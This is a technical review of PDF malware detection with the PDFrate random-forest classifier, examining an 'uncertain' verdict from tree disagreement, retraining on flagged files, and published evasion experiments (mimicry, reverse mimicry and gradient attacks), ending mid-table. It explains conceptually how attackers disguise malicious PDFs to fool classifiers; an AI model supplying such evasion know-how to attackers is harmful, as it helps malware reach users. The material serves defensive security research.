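Smutz and Stavrou suggest using the uncertain rate to judge a classifier when no labels are available. In this test, the classifier with the higher uncertain rate also made more mistakes. The uncertain rates were 3.68% and 18.9%, and the majority votes were wrong on 1.9% and 18.1% of the files, respectively. A high rate is therefore a useful warning, but a low rate is less reassuring because it does not include confident mistakes.

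### Retraining on the files in doubt

Every review also produces a labelled file that the operator can use for training. Smutz and Stavrou tested this with the Contagio classifier and the 10,000 local PDFs they had set aside. The classifier gave 200 of them a vote share above 25%, which classed them as uncertain or malicious. They added those 200 to the training set with the correct labels, retrained the classifier and reran it on the 100,000 test files. For comparison, they also retrained it with random selections of the local files and with all 10,000.

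| Local files added | Benign files called malicious | Benign files uncertain | Malicious files called malicious | Malicious files uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 1,611 | 254 | 19 |
| 2,500 at random | 32 | 363 | 255 | 18 |
| 5,000 at random | 12 | 271 | 255 | 18 |
| 7,500 at random | 7 | 218 | 255 | 18 |
| The 200 flagged files | 12 | 209 | 252 | 21 |
| All 10,000 | 5 | 182 | 255 | 18 |

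Adding the 200 flagged files reduced the number of benign files in the queue from 1,611 to 209. This was nearly as good as adding all 10,000, which took 50 times as much labelling, and better than adding 7,500 at random. Files on which the trees already agreed evidently did little to improve the classifier.

Retraining had a small drawback. Every retrained version gave 14 of the 273 malicious files a vote share between 25% and 50%, where none had been before. Smutz and Stavrou do not consider this harmful, because the files had already been close to 50% and remained in the uncertain band. That is reasonable if someone reviews the queue. An operator who used a majority vote would now miss all 14. (Smutz and Stavrou also write that a majority vote would have missed 14 malicious files among the 200 flagged ones. This may be a slip, since the original classifier missed none of the 273 in the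 test set.)

In their conclusion, Smutz and Stavrou report that only 0.2% of files were uncertain and that excluding them cut the false positive rate from 0.053% to 0.0050% and raised detection from 95% to 100%. They do not name the classifier there, but the numbers fit the Contagio version retrained with all 10,000 local files added. With a majority vote, it calls 53 benign files malicious and detects 259 of the 273 malicious ones, or 95%. With the uncertain band, it calls 5 benign files malicious and detects 255 malicious ones.

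The 100% leaves out the 18 malicious files that the classifier marked as uncertain. The share of all 273 malicious files that it classifies as malicious falls from 95% to 93%. The band is still useful here, because the queue contains only 200 files and 14 of them are malware that a majority vote would have let through. But an operator would get these results only after labelling 10,000 documents from the local network, and only if reviewers caught the 18 uncertain malicious files.

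The retraining test was also fairly easy because Smutz and Stavrou split the traffic at random, so the retraining files came from the same period as the test files. A real operator has to train on past files and classify future ones.

Minnei, Manca and colleagues (2026), in *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time*, kept the files in chronological order. They repeatedly chose a small share of the new files for labelling, retrained the detector and tested it on the next batch. One of their selection methods, margin sampling, picks the files with the lowest value of |2f − 1|, where f is the detector's score. If f is the vote share, this is the formula for mutual agreement. The table gives the average detection rates of their random forests at a false positive rate of 1%, without allowing an uncertain verdict.

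| Files labelled in each batch | Android | Windows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.9% | 56.6% |
| 2%, at random | 74.3% | 72.4% |
| 2%, lowest agreement | 72.9% | 63.6% |
| 10%, at random | 76.0% | 79.0% |
| 10%, lowest agreement | 79.4% | 84.2% |
| All | 83.1% | 86.7% |

Choosing the files with the lowest agreement worked well when analysts could label 10% of each batch. At 2%, the same share as 200 files out of 10,000, it did worse than choosing at random, especially on Windows. Minnei and colleagues explain that a very small selection can be unrepresentative, for example if it is full of outliers. A method called BADGE, which favours variety as well as uncertainty, did better at 2%, reaching 78.6% on Android and 73.5% on Windows.

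PDFrate may have avoided the problem because its classifier was already accurate and the local files were similar to one another. Smutz and Stavrou also labelled the files that the classifier had classified as malicious with high confidence, so they could correct the false alarms among them. Margin sampling would probably skip those files when only a few files can be labelled. An operator with time to label only a few files should therefore include some of the alarms and avoid labelling many similar documents.

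The detector's own confident verdicts cannot replace an analyst's labels. When Minnei and colleagues retrained the Windows forest using only its most confident verdicts on new files as labels, detection dropped from 56.6% to 52.3% or lower. Chinavle and colleagues had more success with automatic labels for spam blogs, but their ensemble was already accurate without retraining.

### What happens to the queue

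Smutz and Stavrou let the operator decide how to use the uncertain verdict. Some operators might lower the alarm threshold to miss less malware or raise it to get fewer false alarms. Others could use agreement to decide which alarms to investigate first. Smutz and Stavrou expect the greatest benefit from sending uncertain files to a different kind of analysis, such as a sandbox or a human expert, and compare this to a spam filter's quarantine folder. The second analysis has to use other evidence, because another static analysis of the same features would probably be just as uncertain.

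Later work treats rejected files similarly. *DRMD* (2025), a paper on detecting malware under concept drift, describes detectors that quarantine files they are likely to misclassify, pending manual inspection. It also notes that methods for choosing which files to reject can be used to choose which files to label, and vice versa. One queue can therefore serve both purposes, as in the PDFrate retraining test.

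Smutz and Stavrou argue that the second check can be relatively resource-intensive because so few files need it. Whether the number of files is manageable depends on the network. If the test traffic covers about six days, the University classifier would send about 76 benign PDFs to review each day. A sandbox that took five minutes per file would finish them in a little over six hours. An analyst who spent 15 minutes on each would need 19 hours, which is more than two full-time people could cover. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) states that neither manual reverse-engineering nor sandbox analysis scales when the aim is to label new malware.

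Smutz and Stavrou expect that reviewing uncertain files will motivate operators rather than tire them, because each label improves the classifier. This is more plausible for the first few hundred files, which greatly improved the Contagio classifier. With the University classifier, an analyst would have opened 455 documents without finding any malware, and might well have stopped looking carefully long before the end.

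## Mimicry attacks on PDFrate

The University classifier's review queue contained no malware on ordinary campus traffic, so the case for keeping the queue depends on whether it catches malicious files altered to look benign. Šrndić and Laskov made such files in 2014 with Mimicus, a free tool they wrote to attack the PDFrate website. Smutz and Stavrou later repeated the attacks and counted how many files fell in the uncertain band.

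### How Mimicus disguises a file

PDFrate counts content even in parts of a file that PDF readers skip. Mimicus exploits this by adding markers for fonts, pages, images and other harmless content to such a part. The document opens as before and the malicious code still works, but PDFrate counts the markers as real content.

Mimicus chooses the decoys by comparing the malicious file with a benign one and shifting as many features as it can to the benign file's values. It does this with 30 randomly chosen benign files, scores the 30 results on a surrogate of PDFrate, and keeps the one with the lowest score. Šrndić and Laskov submitted only that file to the website.

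PDFrate's documentation described 135 of its 202 features. Mimicus could change 68 of those, but it could only increase 33 of the 68. For instance, it could add JavaScript markers but not remove them. The 67 undocumented features probably made little difference to the surrogate. Smutz and Stavrou, who had access to PDFrate's code, found that most of them concerned rare structures and that none ranked among the 20 most important.

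Šrndić and Laskov ran the attacks in four scenarios, labelled by whether the attacker knows the features (F), the training data (T) and the classifier (C). They used a substitute when the attacker lacked the real training data or classifier.

| Scenario | Surrogate classifier | Surrogate's training data |
|---|---|---|
| F | SVM | Substitute files |
| FC | Random forest | Substitute files |
| FT | SVM | The Contagio files that PDFrate used |
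| FTC | Random forest | The Contagio files that PDFrate used |

The substitute files were malicious PDFs uploaded to VirusTotal in March 2012 and benign ones from Google searches. An SVM trained on them classified only 61% of the Contagio files correctly, so the attacker in scenario F had a poor guide for choosing among the 30 disguises.

### The drop in scores and PDFrate's first defence

Šrndić and Laskov started with 100 malicious files from PDFrate's Contagio training set. Because PDFrate had been trained on these files, they were harder to disguise, and 97 of them had a vote share of 100%. Mimicry lowered the median vote share to 42% in scenario F, 37% in FC and 28% in FTC. (The paper's introduction gives about 33% for the least informed attacker, which fits its gradient attack better than its mimicry attack.) In every scenario except F, at least three quarters of the mimicry files scored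 below 50%.

The 14-point gap between F and FTC was smaller than Šrndić and Laskov had expected. They concluded that knowledge of the features matters most, since an attacker who knew only the features could still bring the typical file's score below 50%.

In 2012, PDFrate's developers considered a form of mimicry in which an attacker gives the six most informative features random values typical of benign files. They defended against this by altering some of the malicious training files in the same way and retraining the classifier, which Šrndić and Laskov call vaccination. Šrndić and Laskov tested the defence with ten features instead of six, and it worked well against that attack. But on the FTC mimicry files, the vaccinated classifier's accuracy was below 10%. Vaccinating with mimicry files restored its accuracy, so the defence works if the developers guess the attack correctly.

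In *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2017) retrained an SVM version of PDFrate on evasive files from an automated search tool. It resisted the original mimicry attack but mostly failed against a stronger version, Mimicry+, which imitates the 30 files that the target classifier scores as most benign. They retrained another SVM on feature lists that an algorithm had altered freely, whether or not a real PDF could have those features. This SVM resisted both attacks but detected noticeably less ordinary malware at low false positive rates.

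The uncertain band doesn't require a guess about the attack. It only requires that the disguised files split the vote.

### The same attacks with an uncertain band

Smutz and Stavrou used Mimicus to generate 100 new files for each scenario from the same data and submitted them to PDFrate's Contagio classifier. All the files are malicious. The last column shows how many would pass as benign under an ordinary majority vote.

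| Scenario | Benign (0–25%) | Uncertain (25–50%) | Uncertain (50–75%) | Malicious (75–100%) | Benign by majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered files | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| F | 2 | 70 | 26 | 2 | 72 |
| FC | 7 | 78 | 15 | 0 | 85 |
| FT | 10 | 64 | 26 | 0 | 74 |
| FTC | 33 | 62 | 5 | 0 | 95 |

Under a majority vote, 95 of the 100 files in the FTC scenario pass as benign. With the band, 33 pass and the detector labels the other 67 uncertain. In the other scenarios, between 2 and 10 files pass.

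The improvement comes entirely from the lower edge of the band, because a single threshold at 25% would stop the same files. On the campus traffic, though, that threshold would have raised the University classifier's false alarms from 150 to 510. The band stops the same 510 harmless files but sends 455 of them to review instead of blocking them.

The upper half of the band makes the detector depend more on the reviews. In scenario F, a majority vote would block 28 of the 100 files, while the three-way detector blocks 2 and sends 96 to the queue. An operator who released uncertain files without checking them would let 98 through, whereas a majority vote would let 72 through.

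A sandbox should recognise these files easily, because the decoys don't affect what happens when a PDF reader opens them. Šrndić and Laskov ran all their attack files through Wepawet, a service that executes a PDF's scripts and monitors them, and found that every exploit still worked. They did this to show that the attack was realistic, but it also shows that a different kind of analysis can detect the disguised files.

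### Why most of the files stopped halfway

The files ended up between 25% and 50% partly because Mimicus can't remove the signs of malware. Trees that rely on features it can change will tend to switch to benign, while the rest will tend to keep voting malicious. Stopping early doesn't explain the scores, because Mimicus searches for the lowest score it can find and doesn't stop once it has crossed 50%.

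PDFrate's features are also interdependent, so the finished file rarely has the features that Mimicus was aiming for. Šrndić and Laskov give an example from their gradient attack, which converts features into files in the same way:

| Feature | Original file | Target | Finished file |
|---|---|---|---|
| JavaScript markers | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Font markers | 0 | 86 | 86 |
| Length of the author's name | 0 | 0 | 11 |
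| Position of the first form marker, as a share of the file | 7.0% | 7.0% | 0.7% |

The target specified an author's name of zero length, but also two lower-case letters, one capital, three digits and five other characters in that name. The author's name in the finished file has all eleven characters. The decoys also made the file almost ten times as large, which changed the relative position of a form marker that Mimicus had not modified.

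An attacker can easily list features that would fool the classifier, but a matching file may be hard or impossible to build. Maiorca and colleagues call this the inverse feature-mapping problem. The vaccination experiment offers some evidence of how much it matters. Changing the ten most important features directly in the data greatly reduced the classifier's accuracy, but trying to make the same changes in real PDFs had little effect. Interdependence between features was only part of the reason, since Mimicus could modify just five of the ten.

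Developers usually try to remove redundant features because they add little accuracy. Smutz and Stavrou suggest that PDFrate's redundant features made evasion harder. The results fit this explanation, but neither team tested it by removing those features and repeating the attack.

The number of trees in PDFrate is less of an obstacle than it might seem, because all 1,000 use the same 202 features. One set of decoys therefore changes the input to every tree that tests the affected features. Memarzadehsaghezi, Madani and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors*, write that mutual agreement forces an attacker to fool multiple diverse models simultaneously, but PDFrate's trees share their inputs. Smutz and Stavrou conclude that a successful attack must mimic benign files very closely. Yet a third of the FTC files received benign votes from at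 least three quarters of the trees after changes aimed at only 68 features, though those changes may have affected other features too.

### What a secret training set adds

When the attacker used an SVM, knowing the training data raised the count of files that passed from 2 to 10. When the attacker used a forest, it raised the count from 7 to 33. Knowing the classifier raised the count from 2 to 7 with the substitute data and from 10 to 33 with the real data. Smutz and Stavrou consider knowing the training data slightly more important than knowing the classifier, as Šrndić and Laskov had.

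The evidence for that ranking is weak. It depends on 10 files passing in FT and 7 in FC, and the order reverses under a majority vote, with 74 passing in FT and 85 in FC. Treating the 100 files as a random sample gives 95% confidence intervals of about 5% to 18% for FT, 3% to 14% for FC and 24% to 43% for FTC. The results show that knowing both helps the attacker much more than knowing only one, but they don't establish which of the two matters more.

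The original study helps to explain the jump. With the real training data, the attacker's own forest predicted PDFrate's verdict very well, giving the FTC files a median score of 29% compared with the website's 28%. When the attacker used substitute data, the forest's median was 18%, but the website's median for the same files was 37%. An attacker in scenario FC would therefore have expected more than half of the files to score below 25%, but only 7 of the 100 in the rerun did.

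This difference is more important than it looks from the pass rates, because an attacker chooses which files to send. In scenario FTC, the attacker could test all 100 files offline, discard those that score above 25% and send the rest, most of which would probably pass. The 67 uncertain files would never reach the detector, so the defender would get no warning from the queue. An attacker without the training data can't make this selection reliably. If they sent ten different files, each with an independent 7% chance of passing, there would be about an even chance of at least one getting through, but most of the others would land in the queue and might reveal the attack.

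Smutz and Stavrou also ran the 100 FTC files through the University classifier, whose training files are not public. They treat this as another FC scenario, since the attacker now has the wrong training data. Only 7 of the files passed, compared with 33 on the Contagio classifier. This drop can't be attributed to secrecy alone, because the University classifier also had more than ten times as much training data, and its data was more recent. Comparing FTC with FC on the Contagio classifier isolates the effect of secrecy better, because the target stays the same. The number that passed also fell there, from 33 under FTC to 7 under FC.

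Neither secrecy nor the band does nearly as much alone:

| | Training data known (FTC) | Training data unknown (FC) |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 95 pass | 85 pass |
| Uncertain band from 25% to 75% | 33 pass | 7 pass |

In their 2015 report, Smutz and Stavrou argue that training data is the easiest part of a detector to keep secret. A widely sold product has the same features and algorithm everywhere, so its maker should assume attackers know them. But each operator can add local files to the training data, and has to update it anyway because of concept drift. They also advise operators to hide the exact scores, which PDFrate's website displayed, because an attacker who can query the detector repeatedly could use them to see which changes help.

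### Widening the band under attack

Smutz and Stavrou repeated the University test with different agreement thresholds. The last column shows the cost in harmless campus documents sent to review.

| Agreement threshold | Uncertain band | Attack files called benign | Attack files uncertain | Attack files called malicious | Benign documents uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | none | 84% | 0% | 16% | 0% |
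| 10% | 45–55% | 69% | 23% | 8% | 0.06% |
| 20% | 40–60% | 31% | 65% | 4% | 0.15% |
| 30% | 35–65% | 12% | 84% | 4% | 0.26% |
| 40% | 30–70% | 7% | 92% | 1% | 0.34% |
| 50% | 25–75% | 7% | 92% | 1% | 0.46% |
| 60% | 20–80% | 7% | 93% | 0% | 0.62% |
| 70% | 15–85% | 6% | 94% | 0% | 0.83% |
| 80% | 10–90% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 1.27% |

Even a narrow band stops most of the attack because 72 of the 100 files had vote shares between 35% and 50%, as the differences between the rows show. Another five were between 30% and 35%, none were between 20% and 30%, and the other seven below 50% were between 10% and 20%. Against these files, a threshold of 40% therefore works as well as the usual 50% and sends a quarter fewer harmless documents to review.

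Stopping the last seven attack files requires a threshold of 80%, which nearly triples the number of harmless documents in the queue, from about 455 to 1,270. Under the invented costs used earlier, this would be worthwhile only if the operator expected more than about 75 such files per 100,000 documents. The higher threshold would add more documents to the queue if the traffic were harder to classify. In the VirusTotal test, where half the files were malicious, raising the threshold from 50% to 80% increased the uncertain rate from 3.7% to 22.6%.

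An operator also can't rely on a threshold chosen from this table. The gap between 20% and 30% is based on one tool, one set of 100 malicious files and one classifier. The attack files were made to fool a copy of the Contagio classifier, so nobody had tried to lower their scores on the University classifier.

### What a better mimic could do

Mimicus predates the uncertain band, so the files it produced can't show how an attacker would respond to the band. Mimicus already searched for the lowest score, and an attacker who knew about the band would still do that. But they would have a reason to work harder, because a file that scores 40% would no longer be good enough.

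Mimicus tried only 30 benign files for each malicious one and picked them at random. Mimicry+ was much more effective simply because it chose better files to imitate and discarded results that no longer worked as malware. Tong and colleagues tested it on SVMs, which don't classify by vote, so we can't tell from their results how many of its files would score below 25% on a random forest. But an attacker with an accurate copy of PDFrate could choose the files to imitate in the same way.

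Mimicus used a forest only to choose among finished disguises, but an attacker could also target the forest directly. *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, 2015) presents an algorithm that calculates the smallest change to the features that will flip a tree ensemble's verdict. It reports that random forests were "extremely susceptible" to such changes in a test on images of digits. With PDFs, the attacker would still have to turn the calculated features into a working file, which would again be difficult because the features are interdependent.

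A detector could remove this disguise by parsing the PDF properly and ignoring anything a PDF reader would skip. Šrndić and Laskov acknowledge that their decoys are trivial to detect for someone who knows what to look for. They believe an attacker could hide the changes by rewriting the document's real content, although this would be harder and might break the exploit.

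## Reverse mimicry attacks on PDFrate

*Looking at the bag is not enough to find the bomb* (Maiorca, Corona and Giacinto, 2013) introduced reverse mimicry, an attack that hides malware in a harmless document. The attack doesn't need decoys that a stricter parser could remove. Smutz and Stavrou later tested three versions of it on PDFrate. Most of the files in one version fell in the uncertain band, but very few did in another.

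### Why start with a benign file?

A mimicry attack has to lower a malicious PDF's vote share from near 100%, and most of Mimicus's files got no lower than the uncertain band. A reverse mimicry attack hides malware in a benign PDF instead. On the campus network, 97% of benign documents had a vote share of 5% or less, so an attacker can usually add 20 percentage points before the file reaches the uncertain band. The document's fonts, pages and images are also genuine, so their features are more consistent with one another than Mimicus's decoys were.

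The attacker also needs less information. According to the survey by Maiorca and colleagues, the attacker only has to find a document that the detector classifies as benign, and try a different payload if the first one fails. Tong and colleagues assume that the attacker knows nothing about the classifier. Keeping the training data secret, which helped against Mimicus, therefore withholds little that this attacker needs.

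Some defences against mimicry don't cover reverse mimicry, because the attacker changes a benign file instead of a malicious one. For example, *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) defines five robustness properties, all of which limit how much certain changes to a malicious PDF can affect its verdict. The harder part for the attacker is keeping the malware working. In that paper's version of the attack, some payloads stopped working because they depended on objects left behind in the original file.

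### Three versions of the attack

Maiorca, Corona and Giacinto's team supplied the files for Smutz and Stavrou's test:

- **Embedded executable:** The attacker adds a program that runs when someone opens the document. The addition looks like an ordinary edit, appended as a new version of the document, and PDFrate still counts the contents of the old version.
- **Embedded PDF:** A complete malicious PDF sits in a compressed stream inside the benign one and opens automatically.
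- **Injected script:** The attacker puts malicious JavaScript directly into the benign document. It is the same script that the embedded PDF contains.

There were about 500 files for each version, and Smutz and Stavrou picked 100 of each at random. All of them are malicious.

| Classifier | Version | Benign (0–25%) | Uncertain (25–50%) | Uncertain (50–75%) | Malicious (75–100%) | Benign by majority vote |
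|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contagio | Executable | 77 | 22 | 1 | 0 | 99 |
| Contagio | PDF | 93 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Contagio | Script | 30 | 67 | 3 | 0 | 97 |
| University | Executable | 0 | 4 | 16 | 80 | 4 |
| University | PDF | 81 | 19 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| University | Script | 0 | 22 | 55 | 23 | 22 |

With the Contagio classifier, a majority vote would let 296 of the 300 files through, and the band reduces this to 200. With the University classifier, the number falls from 126 to 81, and all 81 contain embedded PDFs. The band also turns 71 of the University classifier's malicious verdicts into uncertain ones, so an operator who released uncertain files without checking them would let 197 through, more than the 126 under a majority vote.

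The Contagio results may make the band look slightly too good. In the 2013 paper, the average vote share was 7.1% for executables, 0.8% for embedded PDFs and 14.8% for scripts. Smutz and Stavrou measured averages of 17.0%, 3.3% and 31.4% in their test and could not find the reason for the difference. If the script files averaged 14.8%, as in the 2013 paper, at most 59% of them could have scored 25% or more. At least 41% would then have passed as benign, compared with 30% in the test.

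All 100 embedded PDFs are the same document, and the script files all use the same script. The results therefore show how PDFrate's verdict depends on the benign document around the malware, but they are weak evidence of how other malware would score.

### What the University training set changed

The University classifier's larger and newer training set helped most with embedded executables. The Contagio classifier labeled 77 of these files benign, while the University classifier labeled 80 malicious.

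A likely reason is that embedding an executable adds distinctive keywords to the file. Maiorca and Biggio (2017), in *Digital Investigation of PDF Files*, found that PDFrate and two other detectors that examine document structure were especially good at recognising files with embedded executables. They generated their files with Metasploit, a widely available attack tool, using a technique known since 2010. The University collection probably contained more files of this kind, so the trees trained on it could learn to associate the keywords with malware.

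It is impossible to tell how much of the improvement came from size and how much from age. Some of it may also have come from overlap between the training and test files, because Smutz and Stavrou retrained the University classifier after the attack files had arrived on PDFrate's website. The list of training files is not public, but if it includes some of the attack files, the classifier was tested on files it had been trained on.

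Whatever the cause, better training helped more with executables than the band did. Smutz and Stavrou acknowledge that measuring agreement can only help an ineffective classifier to a limited extent. But better training barely helped with embedded PDFs, where benign verdicts fell only from 93 to 81.

### Malware that no tree can see

Because PDFrate doesn't decompress streams, its features describe little more than the harmless document around an embedded PDF. Smutz and Stavrou extracted the embedded PDF and scored it separately. It scored 97.6% with the Contagio classifier and 100% with the University classifier, so both could easily recognise the malware once it was extracted.

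The same PDF had almost no effect on the Contagio classifier when it was embedded in the benign documents. The average vote share of 3.3% corresponds to an average agreement of 0.93, and many ordinary documents score about the same. The University classifier called 81 of the embedded PDFs benign but none of the files with the injected script, which is the same code without the compressed stream around it.

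The other 19 fell in the uncertain band, possibly because of the keywords that make an embedded file open automatically. The hidden PDF was always the same, so differences between the benign documents must explain why these 19 scored higher than the rest.

More trees would not solve this problem. Let φ(x) be the list of features that a detector extracts from file x. If φ(x) = φ(y) for a malicious file x and a benign file y, each tree casts the same vote on both. The files then have the same vote share, so the detector must either send both to review or give both the same verdict, wherever the operator sets the thresholds. Split votes can help identify unfamiliar combinations of features, but not content that the features don't capture.

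Detectors can lose content even without compression. Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026) point out in *More Is Never Less* that many detectors use a fixed vocabulary of text strings, chosen during training, and ignore all others, so two files that differ only in the ignored strings look identical. In their Android data, a vocabulary of 10,000 strings covered a median of only 27% of an app's strings during the test period. The PDF detector Hidost keeps 6,087 of more than 9 million structural paths, which describe where objects sit in a document. The signs of a new kind of malware may therefore be obvious in the file but absent from the features, and nothing in the features would make the classifiers disagree about it.

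### How far unpacking helps

Smutz and Stavrou reply that the PDFrate website is not a realistic deployment. Operators usually run PDFrate inside a larger system that decompresses streams and extracts PDFs from emails and zip archives. Without such a system, they note, PDFrate would also miss a malicious PDF in a zip archive or a Word document.

Good evidence supports this reply. When Smutz and Stavrou scanned the attack files with antivirus software, the software gave the same malware name to the embedded PDFs and the injected scripts, so it had evidently scanned inside the streams. Maiorca and Biggio tested several detectors on 1,500 reverse mimicry files, 500 of each version. Only Slayer NEO, which extracts embedded files and analyses them separately, worked well against embedded PDFs. The later survey by Maiorca and colleagues reports that this approach detects all of them.

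Separate analysis is important because harmless content can otherwise hide the malicious part even after unpacking. PJScan, a detector that analyses JavaScript, had trouble when the benign document already contained scripts. Herzog and colleagues describe another solution, a detector that converts each feature of an app into a list of numbers and keeps only the highest value in each position. In its final stage, higher values can never lower the score, so adding harmless features cannot make an app look safer. None of the five types of attack in their Android tests evaded it. But the method assumes that the malicious features are still visible to the detector, and Herzog and colleagues exclude attacks that disguise them.

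Scoring every part separately also leads to more reviews. On the campus network, the University classifier labeled 0.456% of benign PDFs uncertain. If an archive contains 50 benign PDFs and their scores are independent, there is about a 20% chance that at least one will be labeled uncertain and send the archive to review.

Unpacking also leaves several gaps:

- **Other kinds of malware:** PDFrate can't score an extracted executable, so a different detector has to take over. The survey reports that more than 30% of the executable and script files still got past the detectors that analysed embedded PDFs separately. No detector in Maiorca and Biggio's test caught all three versions reliably.
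- **Disguised contents:** The high scores after extraction come from a single PDF that nobody had disguised. An attacker could apply mimicry to the inner document first, and unpacking would then leave PDFrate with the same problem as in the Mimicus tests.
- **Several layers:** A PDF can contain another PDF that contains a third, so the software has to keep unpacking until it finds nothing more.
- **Disguised keywords:** The PDF format allows more than one way to write the same keyword. Tong and colleagues used this to hide important keywords from a copy of PDFrate's feature extractor. Decompressing the streams does not fix this, because the extractor also has to convert the keywords to a standard form.

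### Newer PDF detectors

In *Analyzing PDFs like Binaries*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested a detector that analyses how a document's objects refer to one another. It converts each object into standardised text, uses a language model to turn the text into numbers, and runs a neural network over the graph of these references. For their reverse mimicry test, they started with 500 files and used a sandbox to check that the malware still worked.

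| Version of the detector | Accuracy on ordinary files | Reverse mimicry files detected |
|---|---|---|
| Language model trained on 65,000 PDFs | 99.93% | 100% |
| Language model trained on 20,000 PDFs | 99.90% | 42% |
| 65,000 PDFs, without the graph | 99.92% | 0% |

The three versions are almost equally accurate on ordinary files, so an operator could not have predicted from their accuracy which one would resist the attack. The best version had a false positive rate of 0.07% on the older collection used for training and testing, but 4.77% on a newer and more varied one, or nearly 4,800 false alarms per 100,000 harmless documents. It still did better than two earlier classifiers designed to resist evasion, one based on the work of Tong and colleagues and the other on *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers*. Those detected a little over half of the attack files and had false positive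 rates of 12.59% and 25.28% on the newer documents.

The detector by Liu and colleagues does not solve the compression problem, because it stores the contents of streams separately and leaves them out of the text it analyses. It can recognise malicious objects that an attacker has added to a document, but a whole PDF inside a compressed stream would appear as one object with a stream attached. *Evasion-Resistant PDF Malware Detection Using Statistical Byte-Level Features* (2026), a master's thesis from the University of Dayton, addresses this more directly by computing features from both the raw and the decoded streams, though this still requires software that can decode them.

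### Abstaining when the detector cannot read a file

Unpacking software can often detect its own failures. A three-way detector could therefore return "uncertain" whenever it cannot decode part of a file, even if all the trees vote benign. Because this check relies on the file rather than the votes, it could catch some cases that vote counting misses.

The number of extra reviews would depend on the PDF parser. Liu and colleagues ran six existing parsers on their two collections, about 65,000 files in total. MuPDF failed on 238 files, or 0.4%, which is close to the share of benign campus documents that the University classifier sent to review. Another parser, borb, failed on 5,971, or 9%. About half of the files were malicious, and malware is often malformed, so failures should be rarer on an ordinary network, but password-protected documents would add to the review queue.

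The reviewer would then have to find a small malicious part in an otherwise normal document. In *VAPD*, Liu, Ming and colleagues (2025) present a detector that can also locate the malicious part, and they report that it does this better than tools that search for known patterns.

Such a rule only works if the software detects the problem. According to the survey by Maiorca and colleagues, Carmony and colleagues found that attackers could evade every PDF parser the researchers examined, through bugs, omissions and ambiguities in the format. If a parser skips a malicious object without reporting an error, neither the parser nor the vote gives the operator a reason to review the file.

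## Gradient attacks on support vector machines and on ensembles of them

Unlike reverse mimicry, which keeps malware out of the features, a gradient attack leaves it there and changes other features until the classifier's formula gives a benign score. Biggio and colleagues demonstrated the method on PDF detectors in 2013, and Šrndić and Laskov built a version of it into Mimicus. Smutz and Stavrou used the attack to test whether an uncertain verdict could also protect SVMs.

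### Following the slope downhill

The gradient of a score gives how fast the score changes as each feature increases. For a linear SVM, g(x) = w·x + b, the gradient is the list of weights w, which is the same for every file. The attacker adds the feature whose weight pushes the score furthest toward benign until that feature reaches its limit, then moves on to the next. In the PDF tests by Biggio and colleagues, the features were keyword counts and the attacker could only add keywords. Five to ten additions were enough to evade a linear SVM almost every time.

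A nonlinear SVM compares a file with training files, so its slope varies from place to place. Far from all the training files, every similarity is close to zero and the score hardly changes, which leaves the attacker with nothing to follow. A surrogate is also least reliable there, because no training data ties its score to the real detector's. Biggio and colleagues dealt with both problems by rewarding the attack for staying near known benign files. Their attacker looks for the file x that minimises

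F(x) = ĝ(x) − (λ/n) Σ k((x − xᵢ)/h)

subject to d(x, x₀) ≤ d_max

Here ĝ is the score from the detector or its surrogate, x₀ is the original malicious file, and d_max limits how far the file may change. The sum over n known benign files xᵢ is a kernel density estimate, which is high where benign files are common, and λ sets its weight. The kernel k measures similarity, which decreases with distance at a rate set by h. Šrndić and Laskov call the method GD-KDE, for gradient descent and kernel density estimation.

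Take an invented SVM with two features, fonts and images, and two training files. The malicious one has neither fonts nor images, and the benign one has five fonts and no images. The score is

g = exp(−M/10) − exp(−B/10) + 0.1

where M and B are the squared distances to the malicious and the benign training file. The attacker has a malicious file with one image and no fonts, and can only add items, one at a time. The table compares an attacker who looks only at the score with one who also uses the density term (with λ = 1, h = 5 and distance measured as the number of items by which two files differ).

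| Items added | Score only (the attacker adds images) | Score and density (the attacker adds fonts) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.34 |
| 3 | 0.29 | −0.14 |
| 5 | 0.13 | −0.73 |

The first image lowers the score slightly more than the first font does, because it moves the file directly away from the malicious example. But adding more images moves the file into empty space, where the score levels off at 0.1 and the file is still classified as malicious. Adding fonts moves the file towards the benign example, and three are enough to evade detection.

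If the constant were −0.1 instead of 0.1, the empty space would count as benign and four images would be enough to evade detection. Biggio and colleagues therefore suggest classifiers that draw a tight boundary around the benign files and treat empty space as malicious, though they expect this to cause more false positives.

The attack stalled in the same way against neural networks in their tests. Descent on the score alone stopped after a few steps for most malicious files, which made the networks look much more robust than the SVMs. With the density term, the attack succeeded far more often. The flat score had blocked one particular attack but had not made the networks hard to evade. A surrogate trained on only 100 files, labelled with the target's own verdicts, worked nearly as well as full knowledge of the target.

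### How much a single SVM's confidence is worth

Šrndić and Laskov ran GD-KDE against two surrogate SVMs, one trained on substitute files (scenario F) and one on PDFrate's Contagio files (scenario FT). The attack moved all 100 malicious files far onto the benign side of both. Smutz and Stavrou regenerated the files and scored them with an SVM from a different software package, which converts the distance from the boundary into a probability that the file is malicious. The average was 8.9% in both scenarios.

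An operator could try to build a three-way detector from this one SVM by treating probabilities between 25% and 75% as uncertain. The average attack file would still get a benign verdict, even if the band were widened to between 10% and 90%. The SVM's confidence rises with distance from the boundary, and the attack works by increasing that distance, so a more successful attack makes the SVM more confident in its wrong verdict.

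### One hundred SVMs with one vote each

Smutz and Stavrou then replaced the single SVM with 100 SVMs and used the share that voted malicious as the score. To make the SVMs differ, they tried training each one on its own random subset of the features (feature bagging) or of the files (bagging of the training data), and they searched over combinations of the two.

The results below are for feature bagging with all the training files. Each column is out of 100 files, and an attack file counts as stopped if its verdict is malicious or uncertain.

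| Features per SVM | Ordinary malware called malicious | Benign files called benign | Attack files stopped (F) | Attack files stopped (FT) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
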